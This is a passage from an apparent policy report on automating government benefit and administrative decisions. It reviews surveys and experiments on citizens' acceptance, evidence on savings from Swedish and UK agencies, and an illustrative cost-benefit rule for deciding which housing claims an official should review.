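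The level of automation probably mattered most in Michigan. A fraud finding requires a judgement about intent, and an official who phoned the claimant could have learned what the imported data lacked. An official who only saw the incomplete data on a screen might have approved the accusation anyway, as the experiments on reviewers suggest. Comparing the error rate before autumn 2015 with the rate for findings that employees had double-checked would better indicate how much their review helped. Better notices and faster hearings would have helped the accused in either case.

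In the Netherlands, a lower level of automation would have had more effect on which families were harmed than on how badly. Without the risk score, officials might have selected families at random, which would have spread the investigations more fairly. But the selected families would still have faced the same recovery rules and courts. At a higher level, with software issuing repayment demands on its own, those rules would have been applied faster and to more people. A law limiting repayment to the amount the authority had overpaid would have protected parents at every level.

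## What degree of automation do citizens accept?

In the four schemes just compared, agencies and legislatures chose how much to automate. The people affected may also have views on this, and a government could treat their acceptance as another criterion. Accepting a level of automation means agreeing that it is appropriate for a certain kind of decision, so a tenant can accept that software decides housing claims and still think the decision on her own claim was wrong.

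### How researchers measure acceptance

The simplest way to measure acceptance is to survey a sample of the population on whether computers should make a certain kind of decision. A good sample shows how common each answer is, but respondents have to imagine both the system and the officials it would replace, and they may imagine very different things.

In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a short description and randomly assign participants to read one of them. One group might read that an official decides housing claims, and another that software does. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their average answers probably comes from the descriptions. But if the versions differ in several ways at once, the researchers can't tell which difference mattered.

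In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two systems that can differ in many features. System A might cost £10 a claim, be right 80 percent of the time and allow no appeal, while system B costs £100, is right 99 percent of the time and allows appeals. Researchers randomize each feature separately in every pair, so over thousands of choices they can estimate how much a single feature changes the probability that people pick a system. Participants also have to make trade-offs, whereas in an ordinary survey they can ask for a system that is cheap, accurate and fully staffed.

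### Tax returns and income support

In autumn 2024, the SOM Institute at Gothenburg University sent a questionnaire to 3,750 randomly chosen residents of Sweden, and 1,801 answered. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, reports the respondents' views on three kinds of decision. The table shows the share who agreed totally or to some extent with each statement about computers deciding instead of civil servants.

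| Statement | Tax returns | Income support | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is appropriate | 77% | 29% | 25% |
| Decisions become more legally secure | 72% | 46% | 36% |
| Decisions become more impartial | 79% | 67% | 65% |
| Decisions take less account of people's situation | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Decisions become less transparent | 71% | 69% | 71% |
| The individual has more work to do | 41% | 47% | 47% |

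Income support is the closest of the three to the tenant's claim. Swedish municipalities pay it to people who can't otherwise support themselves, to cover housing and food. Two-thirds of respondents expected computers to make decisions about it more impartially than officials, but fewer than a third thought computers should make them.

Three-quarters of respondents expected software to ignore people's circumstances in both tax and income support, so this worry alone doesn't explain the gap between the two. They may care about it less for tax, where most people confirm figures that the agency already has. Expectations about legal security differ much more, and people may doubt that a computer can apply the law correctly when the law calls for a judgement about someone's life. Sundberg and colleagues also point out that Swedes trust their tax agency and that nearly everyone has filed a return,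 whereas few people ever apply for citizenship.

More than three-quarters of respondents didn't know that computers make some public decisions, although software alone had decided about nine in ten Swedish income tax returns in 2019. Many of those who approved of automated tax decisions therefore probably didn't know that Sweden already used them.

The survey covered only computers replacing civil servants, so it did not measure support for partial automation. Someone who rejected automated income support might accept software that proposes a decision for an official to approve.

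Other research also finds that acceptance depends on the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes research in which people judged algorithms about as fair as humans at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair at hiring or evaluating staff. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector* (2024), which reports three British studies, finds that people consider AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Participants were sceptical of AI in government but did not want to exclude it entirely. *Legit or Not?* (2025), a master's thesis by Sanchez Velez, reports a Dutch vignette experiment in which 164 participants considered automated decisions less legitimate when the task was complex and when no person oversaw them.

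Comparisons between countries are less common. In both Britain and Japan, people who trust their government are more willing to accept AI in administration, while general trust in other people matters less. People in Japan are both more supportive and more cautious, while opinion in Britain divides more along ideological lines. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* notes that almost all evidence on perceived fairness comes from Western democracies, so a ministry elsewhere shouldn't assume that these results apply to its citizens.

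### What people would give up for an official

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used a conjoint experiment to weigh human involvement against other features of decision-making systems. They recruited 2,143 UK residents from an online panel in December 2019. Each participant compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. Participants saw one of two versions of the parking task. In one, the council had little discretion and issued permits by location. In the other, it had a lot of discretion and judged people's needs and caring responsibilities.

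All the systems used AI, and the official's share of the decision was 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change altered the probability that participants chose a system.

| Change in the system | Visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's share rises from 0 to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official's share rises from 0 to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
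| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80 to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80 to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Human involvement affected support much less than accuracy, cost or a right to appeal did. For visas, removing the right to appeal lowered support more than twice as much as a 75 percent human share raised it. Human involvement had even smaller effects on perceived fairness, which participants rated separately.

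Only the 4-point visa effect is statistically reliable. The parking effects, of 3 and 4 points, are significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Horvath and colleagues conclude that people wanted to limit the official's share to 25 percent when the council had a lot of discretion, but that conclusion depends on one of these weak results. If it held up, it would mean that people sometimes prefer software in cases where an official would have the most room to favour someone.

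If support for a visa system falls evenly as the cost rises from £10 to £100, the 4 points of support gained from a 75 percent human share are worth roughly £45 per application. The uncertainty in the 4 points alone gives a range of about £20 to £70. On the same assumption, participants would have traded the human share for about 5 percentage points of accuracy, such as a rise from 80 to 85 percent. For parking permits with little discretion, the human share is worth only about £12.

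It's also unclear who would pay. In the article's list of features, the cost falls on the applicant, but in its sample visa question, it falls on the government. Few of the participants would ever need a British work visa, so they may have seen the cost as falling either on strangers or on themselves as taxpayers.

The size of each effect also depends on the range the researchers chose. Raising accuracy from 80 to 99 percent cuts wrong decisions from 200 to 10 in every 1,000, which almost anyone would want. The highest level of human involvement was 75 percent, so the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred a system without AI. Participants may also have struggled to picture an official who makes "25 percent" of a decision, which could mean deciding one case in four or having a quarter of the say in every case.

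Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make bad systems more acceptable, but found little evidence for this. For example, people didn't consistently value the official more when the algorithm was less accurate. The main exception was that expensive parking permits with little discretion lost less support when the official's share was 75 percent. But only one of the 66 such combinations they tested passed the usual 5 percent test, and chance alone would produce about three.

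The experiment didn't include waiting time, and none of the other studies discussed here measures how much it matters to citizens. This gap is important because a quick answer is one of the main benefits automation can offer the tenant. A housing office could measure the trade-off by offering tenants a real choice between a decision from software tomorrow and one from an official in three weeks, and varying the wait. Even then, a tenant who owes rent on Friday might choose the software because she can't wait for the official, so her choice wouldn't show that she considers an automated decision appropriate.

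### More trust, less control

In the conjoint experiment, people compared AI systems with one another. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, instead compared AI with the way officials do the work now. They gave 1,201 people in the UK three short descriptions to read, one each about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each description came in one of five versions:

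- Officials do the work.
- AI does routine work, with practical benefits.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state becomes dependent on it and loses its own expertise.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions fully.
- AI brings the same benefits, but it is hard to see how it reaches its decisions.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control. One question about control was whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affect participants' lives.

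The version with only benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. People could therefore like what the technology did for public services and still feel that they had less say over government. An agency that surveyed only trust or satisfaction would miss this sense of lost control.

The warnings had much larger effects. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 in the versions about dependency and opaque decisions, and to 5.36 in the one about contesting decisions. Trust fell below its level in the version with officials, even though participants had also read about the benefits. Between 66 and 71 percent of participants who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

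Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe a pattern in which a government automates because the early results are good, the public gradually notices the risks, and support falls. The experiment is consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it, because participants read one paragraph rather than living with a system for years. Most people in Sweden accept the automated processing of tax returns, which the state introduced long ago. This may not contradict the prediction, because most Swedes in the survey didn't know about automated decisions, so perhaps they haven't yet reached the stage at which support would fall.

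The experiment also had no version that warned about the faults of human officials. The tenant might feel just as powerless after reading that human decisions take months, vary between officials and are hard to appeal. The results show that people respond strongly to warnings about AI, but not that they would feel more in control under the current system if they knew as much about its faults.

The questions measured how people feel about government in general, which can differ from how much control they have over their own cases. A tenant who could correct her income figure before a refusal might still feel that the country is losing control to machines.

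### When ratings and interviews disagree

People may answer questions about automation differently after using a system than after reading about one. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk in a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which researchers simulate some or all of the machine's behaviour. Each participant renewed an identity card (low stakes) and applied for social housing (high stakes). The AI either decided alone, decided under a civil servant's supervision, or advised a civil servant who decided.

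Neither the stakes nor the division of work had a statistically significant effect on the participants' ratings. In interviews, however, participants wanted human involvement that was meaningful rather than symbolic. They also wanted a conversation before the decision, so that they could explain their circumstances, and another afterwards to make appealing easier.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes the two tasks in more detail, though it is a consulting company's summary of the study and so a weaker source. Participants acted for a fictional man whose identity card had expired and who wanted a larger flat so that his son could stay with him. They readily accepted AI alone for the card because it was efficient, and some thought human oversight of that task was unnecessary or even counterproductive. But they wanted a person to make the decision about the flat, which required discretion.

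One possible reason the ratings don't show this preference is that each of the three groups had only about 14 people. Comparing two groups that small reliably detects only very large differences, of about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) or more. Even the warnings in the British vignette experiment had smaller effects on perceived control, of 0.84 to 0.89. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that the division of work made no difference.

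Sample size explains the result of the task comparison less well, because all 43 people did both tasks. Another possible explanation is that participants didn't notice who was deciding. According to OwnYourAI, they often assumed the AI was mainly in control even when a civil servant had the final say. If all three groups thought they were dealing with a machine, they had little reason to rate it differently. A civil servant who carefully corrects the machine's mistakes may therefore not increase acceptance if the applicant never sees or hears from her.

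The ratings and the interviews also measured different things. A participant rates the procedure she has just been through, and she may have found a polite kiosk with a clear explanation fair enough. In an interview, she can think about what she would want if her own son needed the room. Both answers can be sincere, but asking about human involvement draws attention to it, and interviewees can say they want it without giving anything up. In the conjoint experiment, where people had to trade human involvement against other features, they gave up only a little to get it.

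The most useful result for the tenant's office is probably that people wanted to explain their circumstances before the decision. Sweden's duty to let people comment beforehand would give them that chance, which they don't get when an official signs the decision without speaking to them.

### Should acceptance set the level?

The simplest proposal would be to automate the decisions that most people accept having automated. Based on the Swedish figures, software would decide tax returns, and officials would decide income support and citizenship. This rule would be easy to explain and would give citizens some influence over a choice that agencies now often make alone.

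But people can accept a system that does harm. In the British experiment, a favourable description was enough to raise trust. The Australian government could have similarly described Robodebt as a quick way to recover overpaid benefits, and a survey would not have revealed the flaw in its income averaging. The harm also fell mostly on benefit recipients, who would be a minority in any national sample, so the average answer could hide severe harm to them, just as a total impact score can.

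People can also reject a system that would serve them better. Suppose a trial showed that software made half as many wrong decisions on income support as officials did. If the office kept its officials because 71 percent of the public disliked automation, the extra mistakes would harm applicants, although few of the people surveyed might ever apply. Respondents might change their minds if they saw the trial's results, since accuracy mattered so much in the conjoint experiment.

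Accuracy alone may not persuade them, though. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. He argues that a system can work well without being seen as legitimate. Social media companies, for example, gave people new ways to speak but faced doubts about their right to set the rules. People also want to know who made the rules, understand the reasons for a decision and have a real chance to challenge it. If they don't see a system as legitimate, he expects them to resist it and cooperate less voluntarily. A tenant who considers the office's software illegitimate may stop reporting changes in her income, which would make its decisions less accurate.

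Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, and people can be wrong. An office could win acceptance by telling tenants that an official reviews every refusal, even if she approves each one in five seconds. That belief would make the system legitimate in his sense while it lasted, but it wouldn't protect tenants from wrong refusals.

Some limits should also hold whatever the majority thinks. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* treats which decisions must stay under human control as a constitutional question, because those decisions affect fairness and rights. On this view, an unpopular group shouldn't lose its right to individual consideration just because most people would let software decide its cases.

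Strong public support for automation therefore doesn't excuse an office from checking its error rate. If people strongly oppose it, the office should find out what they object to, since the remedy may not be a different level of automation. If tenants fear that software will ignore their circumstances, the office could let them comment before it issues a refusal. If they fear being unable to challenge a refusal, a fast appeal to an official may reassure them more than having an official sign every letter.

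Surveys are poorly suited to finding out why people object, and longer discussions may do better. ai@cam (2026), an initiative at the University of Cambridge, reports on a public dialogue in which 29 residents developed principles and conditions for AI in local government. Their conclusions helped set the criteria for funding six projects, and 26 participants then joined a second phase about those projects. The organisers added three people to better represent lower socio-economic groups, particularly those with experience of social housing. A group this small can't show how common a view is, but people who have lived in social housing may raise problems that a national survey would miss.

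## What does a higher level save, and when is human review worth its cost?

In the British conjoint experiment, accuracy and cost affected people's choices much more than an official's involvement did. To weigh accuracy and cost for its own claims, an office needs to know how much it saves by taking an official out of a step and how many mistakes the official would have prevented. Estimates of possible savings are much easier to find than measurements of actual ones.

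### A minute on every transaction

Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024), in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, estimated how much routine work UK central government could automate. They listed 377 services with a page on the government's website. Together, these services handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks of whether someone has taxed a vehicle, many made by number-plate cameras. They therefore concentrated on 201 services that require a bureaucratic decision, such as whether to issue a passport. These handle about 143 million transactions a year.

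They estimated the potential for automation in four steps:

1. They read each service's web page and guidance, followed the application process, and inferred what officials would have to do.
2. They matched this work to tasks on an international list of 193. The average service had about seven.
3. They classified each task as routine or non-routine. Routine tasks are repetitive and follow rules, while non-routine tasks need things like analysis or personal contact.
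4. They calculated the share of routine tasks in each service. If it was at least 75 percent, they called the service highly automatable.

By this measure, 149 of the 201 services are highly automatable, and they handle 84 percent of the 143 million transactions. Saving an average of one minute per transaction in these services would free about 2 million working hours a year, roughly what 1,200 full-time employees work.

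Straub and colleagues assumed the one-minute figure rather than measuring it. A one-minute saving equals about a quarter of one percent of the UK's roughly 500,000 civil servants, while a ten-minute saving would equal 12,000 employees. They also had no measure of how much of this work the government had already automated, so it may already have made part of the saving.

The 75 percent threshold counts tasks, regardless of how long they take. A housing benefit service with six routine tasks and two non-routine ones would just reach it. But if the non-routine tasks were judging a tenant's normal income and deciding whether she was in exceptional hardship, they might take most of an official's day. Benefits were among the least automatable topics in the study, and driving was among the most. The researchers also worked from their desks, without help from the people who run the services.

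The study underestimates the potential in other ways. It counts only transactions that start a service, so it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the later work on nearly 1.4 million existing claims. It also leaves out local government and the health service.

Straub and colleagues separately examined 20 services with a lower share of routine tasks to see whether generative AI could help. They rated the potential as medium for 14 and high for one, which registers landlords' exemptions from energy efficiency standards. These ratings don't distinguish between helping an official and replacing one, so they can't show which level of automation would produce a saving.

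### What agencies have saved

The best evidence of results comes from Sweden. According to the 2020 audit, software alone made 82 percent of the decisions about people and firms that the 13 agencies reported for 2019. In its full report, Riksrevisionen, the Swedish audit office, also gives an average automation level of 69 percent across the agencies' 112 automated processes, and concludes that officials decide almost a third of cases. But by its own totals, officials made only about 12 percent of the decisions in those processes. The 69 percent average probably gives small and large processes equal weight.

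A high share of automated decisions doesn't prove a large saving. Software decides 70 to 80 percent of cases alone in the three mixed Danish policy areas described earlier, but if an official could have settled each of those cases in two minutes, officials still have most of the work to do.

All but one of the Swedish agencies said that people got decisions faster after automation. The figures for parental benefit, which Sweden automated in January 2014, are more specific:

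| | Before or soon after automation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions made by software alone | 28% (2014) | 56% (2019) |
| Applicants who got a decision within 30 days | 88% (2013), 94% (2014) | 94% (2018–19) |
| Average time to a decision | 6.7 days (2015) | 8.3 days (2019) |

The share of applicants who got a decision within 30 days rose in the first year and then stayed the same, although software's share of the decisions doubled. The average time to a decision increased, partly because of new guidance on how to assess income. Some of the early improvement may also have come from people applying online instead of on paper.

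In 2019, fully automated decisions on parental benefit took 3.1 days on average. The overall average implies that the other decisions took about 15 days. The difference doesn't measure the time automation saves, because the software passes the complicated cases and all refusals to officials.

Sometimes software can't speed up the step that causes the delay. Software grants a simple application for a driving licence permit on the day the application is complete, but applicants for ordinary licences waited 21 days on average in 2019. The agency counts the wait from the day the application arrives, and the applicant often takes the eye test after that.

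The Swedish National Audit Office found that administrative costs fell for all three schemes it examined closely, but it could attribute the fall to automation only for parental benefit. The agencies hadn't always checked whether automation had the effects they wanted on their work and finances, and had documented some of their checks poorly.

Later projects may also save less than earlier ones. The processes that Swedish agencies automated first generally cover more decisions each than later ones. The agencies automated 97 of the 112 processes after 2000. They said the main obstacles to automating more included complex rules, outdated IT systems and case volumes too small to justify the effort.

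In *When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?*, written for the Inter-American Development Bank, Estevez, Janowski and Roseth (2024) compiled 12 case studies from eight countries and the EU. They conclude that automation can make government significantly more efficient, but that the demand for staff falls only gradually. The gradual fall is plausible, because software that saves each official an hour a day doesn't eliminate any one official's job. An office can leave posts empty when people retire, or use the saved hours to handle more claims or talk to claimants for longer. Longer conversations may be valuable, but they won't appear as a saving in the budget.

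Twelve selected cases can't show how much a typical project saves. Estevez and colleagues also list ways that projects fail, such as wasting time and money or leaving the original problem unsolved. Some governments have nevertheless set savings targets in advance. According to Røhl, the Danish government published a vision in 2022 of automating, over ten years, manual work equivalent to that of 10,000 public servants.

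Much of the evidence on language models comes from users' own estimates of the time they save. In June 2025, the UK's Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial in which about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for tasks such as drafting and summarising. The participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of a working day. An evaluation of the same tool at the Department for Business and Trade, also published in 2025, found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Neither trial tested a system that decides claims, so both give only indirect evidence of what a benefits office would gain.

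### Costs that the office may not count

Software has large fixed costs. Suppose a system costs £3 million to set up, lasts five years, and needs £400,000 of maintenance a year, so its fixed cost is £1 million a year. If it saves half an hour of an official's time on each claim, and an hour costs the office £40, it saves £20 per claim and breaks even at 50,000 claims a year. The median service in the British study handles about 44,000 transactions a year, so with these invented figures automation would lose money in more than half of the services.

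An office with 100,000 claims a year would save £1 million a year after fixed costs. But if Parliament replaced the scheme after two years, the set-up cost would be £1.5 million a year instead of £600,000, and the yearly saving would shrink to £100,000. Early replacement is a realistic risk. Straub and colleagues could find recorded transaction volumes for only 118 of their 377 services, which they attribute to how often services change. Some services were only a few years old and dealt with the pandemic or Brexit. The researchers therefore recommend automating general procedures, which the government can keep using when a particular service ends.

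Errors cost money too. If the new system wrongly refused 500 more tenants a year than officials had, and each appeal and correction cost £400, the office would lose another £200,000 a year. Only the extra errors count, because officials made mistakes before. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that human judgement has well-documented errors and biases, both in individuals and in groups. An office that never measured its old error rate can't tell whether the software has increased or reduced the cost of mistakes.

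A report by the Roosevelt Institute, an American research organisation, describes how such costs can fall on the staff who remain. One US state moved work on applications for assistance to a centralised call centre. Employees there lacked the experience to handle complex calls and had more documents than they could index. Denials rose by 50 percent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, so the state also had to replace their experience. In Australia, compensation and the cost of unwinding Robodebt turned a planned saving into a loss.

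The office's accounts do not include the extra work that falls on claimants. Suppose each tenant spends 15 minutes more on the web form than on the paper form, perhaps because she has to enter figures that a clerk used to look up. For 100,000 tenants this adds up to 25,000 hours, half the time the officials save. Some tenants will also need help from a relative or an advice centre.

Automation can reduce work for both officials and the public, as when the Swedish tax agency fills in a return before the taxpayer sees it. An office could check whether its own system does this by timing a sample of claimants as well as its officials.

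### Where saving and control conflict

Automation doesn't always force an office to choose between efficiency and other qualities. In *Automated, administrative decision-making and good governance*, Roehl and Hansen (2024) reviewed social science research from 2000 to 2020 and identified 6 synergies, 11 trade-offs and 3 limits involving nine values: accountability, efficiency, equality, fairness, resilience, responsiveness, privacy, the rule of law and transparency. They call the synergies "low-hanging fruits" and the trade-offs and limits "hard cases", in which automation challenges good government.

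Røhl's thesis combines this review with his Danish research in a broader overview, which lists 36 ways automation may support or undermine nine slightly different values. The table gives the counts and an example of each kind.

| Value | May support it | May undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 2, such as standard texts that give complete reasons | 4, such as software too opaque to explain |
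| Carefulness | None | 3, such as wrong decisions from poor data |
| Efficiency | 2, such as lower costs | None |
| Fairness | 2, such as less corruption | 3, such as bias in the data |
| Resilience | None | 2, such as exposure to cyberattacks |
| Respect for privacy | 2, such as fewer officials seeing personal data | 2, such as more use of large data sets |
| Responsiveness | 2, such as advice suited to the person | 6, such as fewer ways to give feedback |
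| Rule of law | 1, greater consistency | 2, such as unlawful limits on discretion |
| Transparency | 3, such as better access to information | None |

Automation undermines a value in 22 of these ways and supports a value in 14. These counts don't show that automation does more harm than good, because Røhl didn't estimate how large or important any of the effects are. A single large effect, such as a big cost saving or a serious loss of accountability, could outweigh several minor ones.

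The table does help an office find improvements that involve no trade-off. The office can show the tenant how far her claim has got, explain a refusal in a complete standard text, and hide her personal details from officials who don't need them, while spending less.

In other cases the same feature is both useful and harmful. Giving officials less discretion makes decisions more consistent, but it can also prevent officials from using discretion that the law requires them to use. Reducing human involvement makes favouritism and bribery harder, but it also removes the person who might have noticed an unusual month of overtime. Better software can't separate these effects, because they have the same cause, but an office can limit the feature to claims where the benefit is larger than the harm.

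The entry for carefulness is surprising, since the Danish insiders Roehl interviewed expected carefulness to benefit most from automation. The difference is probably partly due to classification, because the thesis counts consistency under the rule of law, while the interview study included equal treatment in carefulness. One of the three threats to carefulness is a lack of quality assurance. Here saving conflicts directly with control, because an office has to pay someone to check its decisions.

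### When a review pays for itself

An office can work out which claims are worth the cost of review. Let *p* be the probability that the software's decision on a claim is wrong, and *q* the probability that it is still wrong after an official reviews it. The review costs *c*, and a wrong decision does harm worth *H* on average.

Without a review, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. With one, the expected harm and the review together cost *q* × *H* + *c*. The office should therefore review the claim when

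(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c*.

The benefit of a review is the value of the harm it prevents. This depends on how much the official improves on the software's decision, so a high error rate in the software isn't enough to justify a review.

Officials A and B from the earlier discussion of override rates show why. Official A's review reduced the errors in 1,000 proposals from 50 to 49, and official B's reduced them to 11. If an error costs £2,000, official A's review saves £2 per proposal and official B's saves £78. If each review costs £40, the office should pay for official B's work and either retrain official A or give her a better screen.

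The rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow considered programs that can either classify a pattern, such as a printed letter, or decline to. He showed that a program should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with declining. In the notation used here, the program sends a claim to a reviewer when *p* is greater than *c* / *H*. This is the same rule if the reviewer never makes a mistake (*q* = 0).

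Later research dropped that assumption. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel describe "learning to defer", in which a system learns to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who will receive the case. It might keep a difficult case that people usually get wrong and pass on an easier one that they handle well. A housing office can do this without a learned system by sorting its claims into a few groups, measuring *p* and *q* in each, and writing down which groups go to an official.

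### An invented year of 100,000 claims

Suppose the housing office sorts its claims into simple, medium and hard. A review takes an hour and costs £40, and a wrong decision does £2,000 of harm on average.

| | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 70,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong without review (*p*) | 0.5% | 3% | 15% |
| Wrong after review (*q*) | 0.4% | 2% | 6% |
| Harm prevented per review | £2 | £20 | £180 |
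| Review cost per error prevented | £40,000 | £4,000 | £444 |

Only the hard claims pass the test, since £180 is more than £40. Chow's threshold would be £40 / £2,000, or 2 percent, so his rule would also send the medium claims to officials. That would waste money, because the officials correct only a third of the errors in those claims.

The office can compare three policies. The costs leave out the software itself, which is the same in each.

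| Policy | Cost of reviews | Wrong decisions | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | £0 | 2,450 | £4.9m | £4.9m |
| Review every claim | £4m | 1,280 | £2.56m | £6.56m |
| Review hard claims only | £0.4m | 1,550 | £3.1m | £3.5m |

Reviewing only the hard claims prevents 900 of the 1,170 errors that universal review would prevent, at a tenth of the cost. It needs about six full-time officials instead of about 59. But it leaves 270 more tenants with a wrong decision, and the office should be prepared to justify that to them.

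The result depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If they left 13 percent of the hard claims wrong instead of 6, each review would prevent exactly £40 of harm, and reviewing the hard claims would cost the same in total as full automation. Cutting each review from an hour to four minutes would lower its cost, but the value of the harm it prevented could easily fall below even that lower cost.

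Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error causes. If an error costs £10,000 on average, reviewing a medium claim prevents £100 of harm and becomes worthwhile. The total cost would then be £14.7 million with review of the medium and hard claims, compared with £15.9 million with review of the hard claims alone and £16.8 million with review of every claim. Reviewing a simple claim would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than £40,000.

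### Nobody knows the error rates

A real office would have to measure the numbers in the table. It can recheck a random sample of decisions from the original records, but, as with seeded errors, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If it rechecks 100 reviewed hard claims and finds 6 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 percent. At the top of that range, the reviews would only break even. If it rechecks 400 and finds 24 wrong, the range narrows to about 4 to 9 percent.

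For the simple claims, the office would need to recheck about 70,000 decisions of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. It doesn't need to know whether the rate fell, because even a perfect reviewer could prevent only £10 of harm per simple claim, and a routine review costs £40. The quality of the review matters most for the medium claims. A perfect reviewer would prevent £60 of harm in each, so reviewing them would be worthwhile if the reviewer left fewer than 1 percent wrong.

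Some claims may also be sorted into the wrong group. The tenant's claim would probably count as simple, because her wage is a clear figure from an official register and is above the limit. Suppose that 1,000 of the 70,000 simple claims involve an unusual month like hers, and that the software decides 30 percent of those claims wrongly. They would account for 300 of the 350 errors among the simple claims. If review reduced their error rate to 10 percent, it would prevent an average of £400 of harm per claim. The office could find many of these claims with the routing rule suggested earlier for unusually high wages, but it would have to recheck a random sample of simple claims to discover that it needed the rule.

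In Sweden, the auditors found that agencies did too little of this checking. In *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*, parliament's constitution committee (Konstitutionsutskottet) said it expected the government to follow the agencies' work and the agencies to have what they need to make correct decisions. It proposed that parliament take no further action.

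### One fault in thousands of claims

Under the rule, the value of a review depends only on the claim being reviewed. But a review can also uncover a fault that affects other claims. For example, a review might have uncovered the fault in Robodebt's income averaging.

Suppose an update to the housing software causes wrong decisions on an additional 2 percent of simple claims. That is 1,400 more wrong decisions a year, with harm of £2.8 million, or about £7,700 a day. If officials review no simple claims, the office may not find out until appeals pile up. If officials instead check 100 random simple claims a month, the office pays £48,000 a year for reviews that would not be done under the rule. The checks are worth their cost if they help the office discover one such fault a week earlier.

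Some errors are normal, so one wrong claim in a sample may not reveal the fault. Somebody therefore also has to compare the causes that officials record.

### What is a wrong decision worth?

The £2,000 figure for *H* is the least certain number in the example. Suppose that 99 percent of errors cost the tenant £500 in money and trouble, and 1 percent lead to an eviction, which the office values at £150,000. The average is then about £2,000. If the office left evictions out, *H* would fall to £500, and a review of a hard claim would be worth £45, barely more than it costs. If the office valued an eviction at £1 million, *H* would rise to about £10,500, and officials would have to review the medium claims too. The level of automation for the 20,000 claims therefore depends on the value the office places on preventing an eviction.

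Statisticians cannot settle that question. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* describes choosing an acceptable error rate as an important value judgement, and calls on public authorities to make their analysis of errors transparent and understandable. de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, find that existing tools for governing AI often lack clear definitions of harm and benefit, and practical methods for weighing competing values. An office could at least publish its value for *H* and show how a higher or lower value would change the routing. A critic who thinks an eviction is worse than the office assumes could then see which claims should go to an official.

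An office that leaves claims unreviewed because officials cost too much has put an upper limit on the value of the harm, even if it never wrote the figure down. In the example, leaving the medium claims to software makes sense only if the average error does less than £4,000 of harm. Some people would refuse to put a price on an eviction at all, but the stronger objection is that an average lets small conveniences for many people outweigh a disaster for a few. To prevent this, the office could send every claim with a known risk of eviction to an official and use the rule for the rest.

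Using a single value for *H* also assigns the same cost to wrong refusals and wrong grants. If a wrong refusal costs £5,000 and a wrong grant costs £500, reviewing a medium claim is worth £50 when the software proposes a refusal and £5 when it proposes a grant. An official should then review the refusals, and software can issue the grants, as in Sweden's parental benefit system.

Reviews can also do harm by causing delay. If a review keeps a tenant waiting for 12 days, and each day costs her £5 in late fees or borrowing, the review costs £100 instead of £40. Hard claims would still be worth reviewing at £180, but full automation would now be the better choice if officials left more than 10 percent of them wrong. An office that ignored the waiting time would review too many claims.

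### Who bears the errors?

Averages can hide differences between groups of people as well as rare disasters. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 medium claims come from people with irregular working hours. The software gets 12 percent of their claims wrong, and reviews reduce this to 4 percent. For the other 18,000, the error rate is 2 percent and reviews barely improve it. The average error rate for all medium claims is still 3 percent without review and 2 percent with it, so the office would review none of them. But a review is worth £160 for someone with irregular hours and only about £4 for the others.

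The office should therefore calculate the rates for different groups before it decides where to send claims. It can then route claims by the feature that causes the errors, in this case a wage that varies from month to month. Routing by nationality or another characteristic correlated with irregular work would be less accurate and could be unlawful discrimination. It might also subject one group to extra delays and questions.

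Measuring harm in money can disadvantage poor tenants too. If the office counts only the benefit that a wrong refusal withholds, a tenant with a low rent has a low *H*, and her claim is less likely to get a review. Yet £300 may matter more to her than £900 does to someone with savings. The office could give more weight to losses for people with less money, or set a maximum error rate for every group. Either choice would raise the total cost in the table, which counts every pound of harm equally.

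### Rights that come before the calculation

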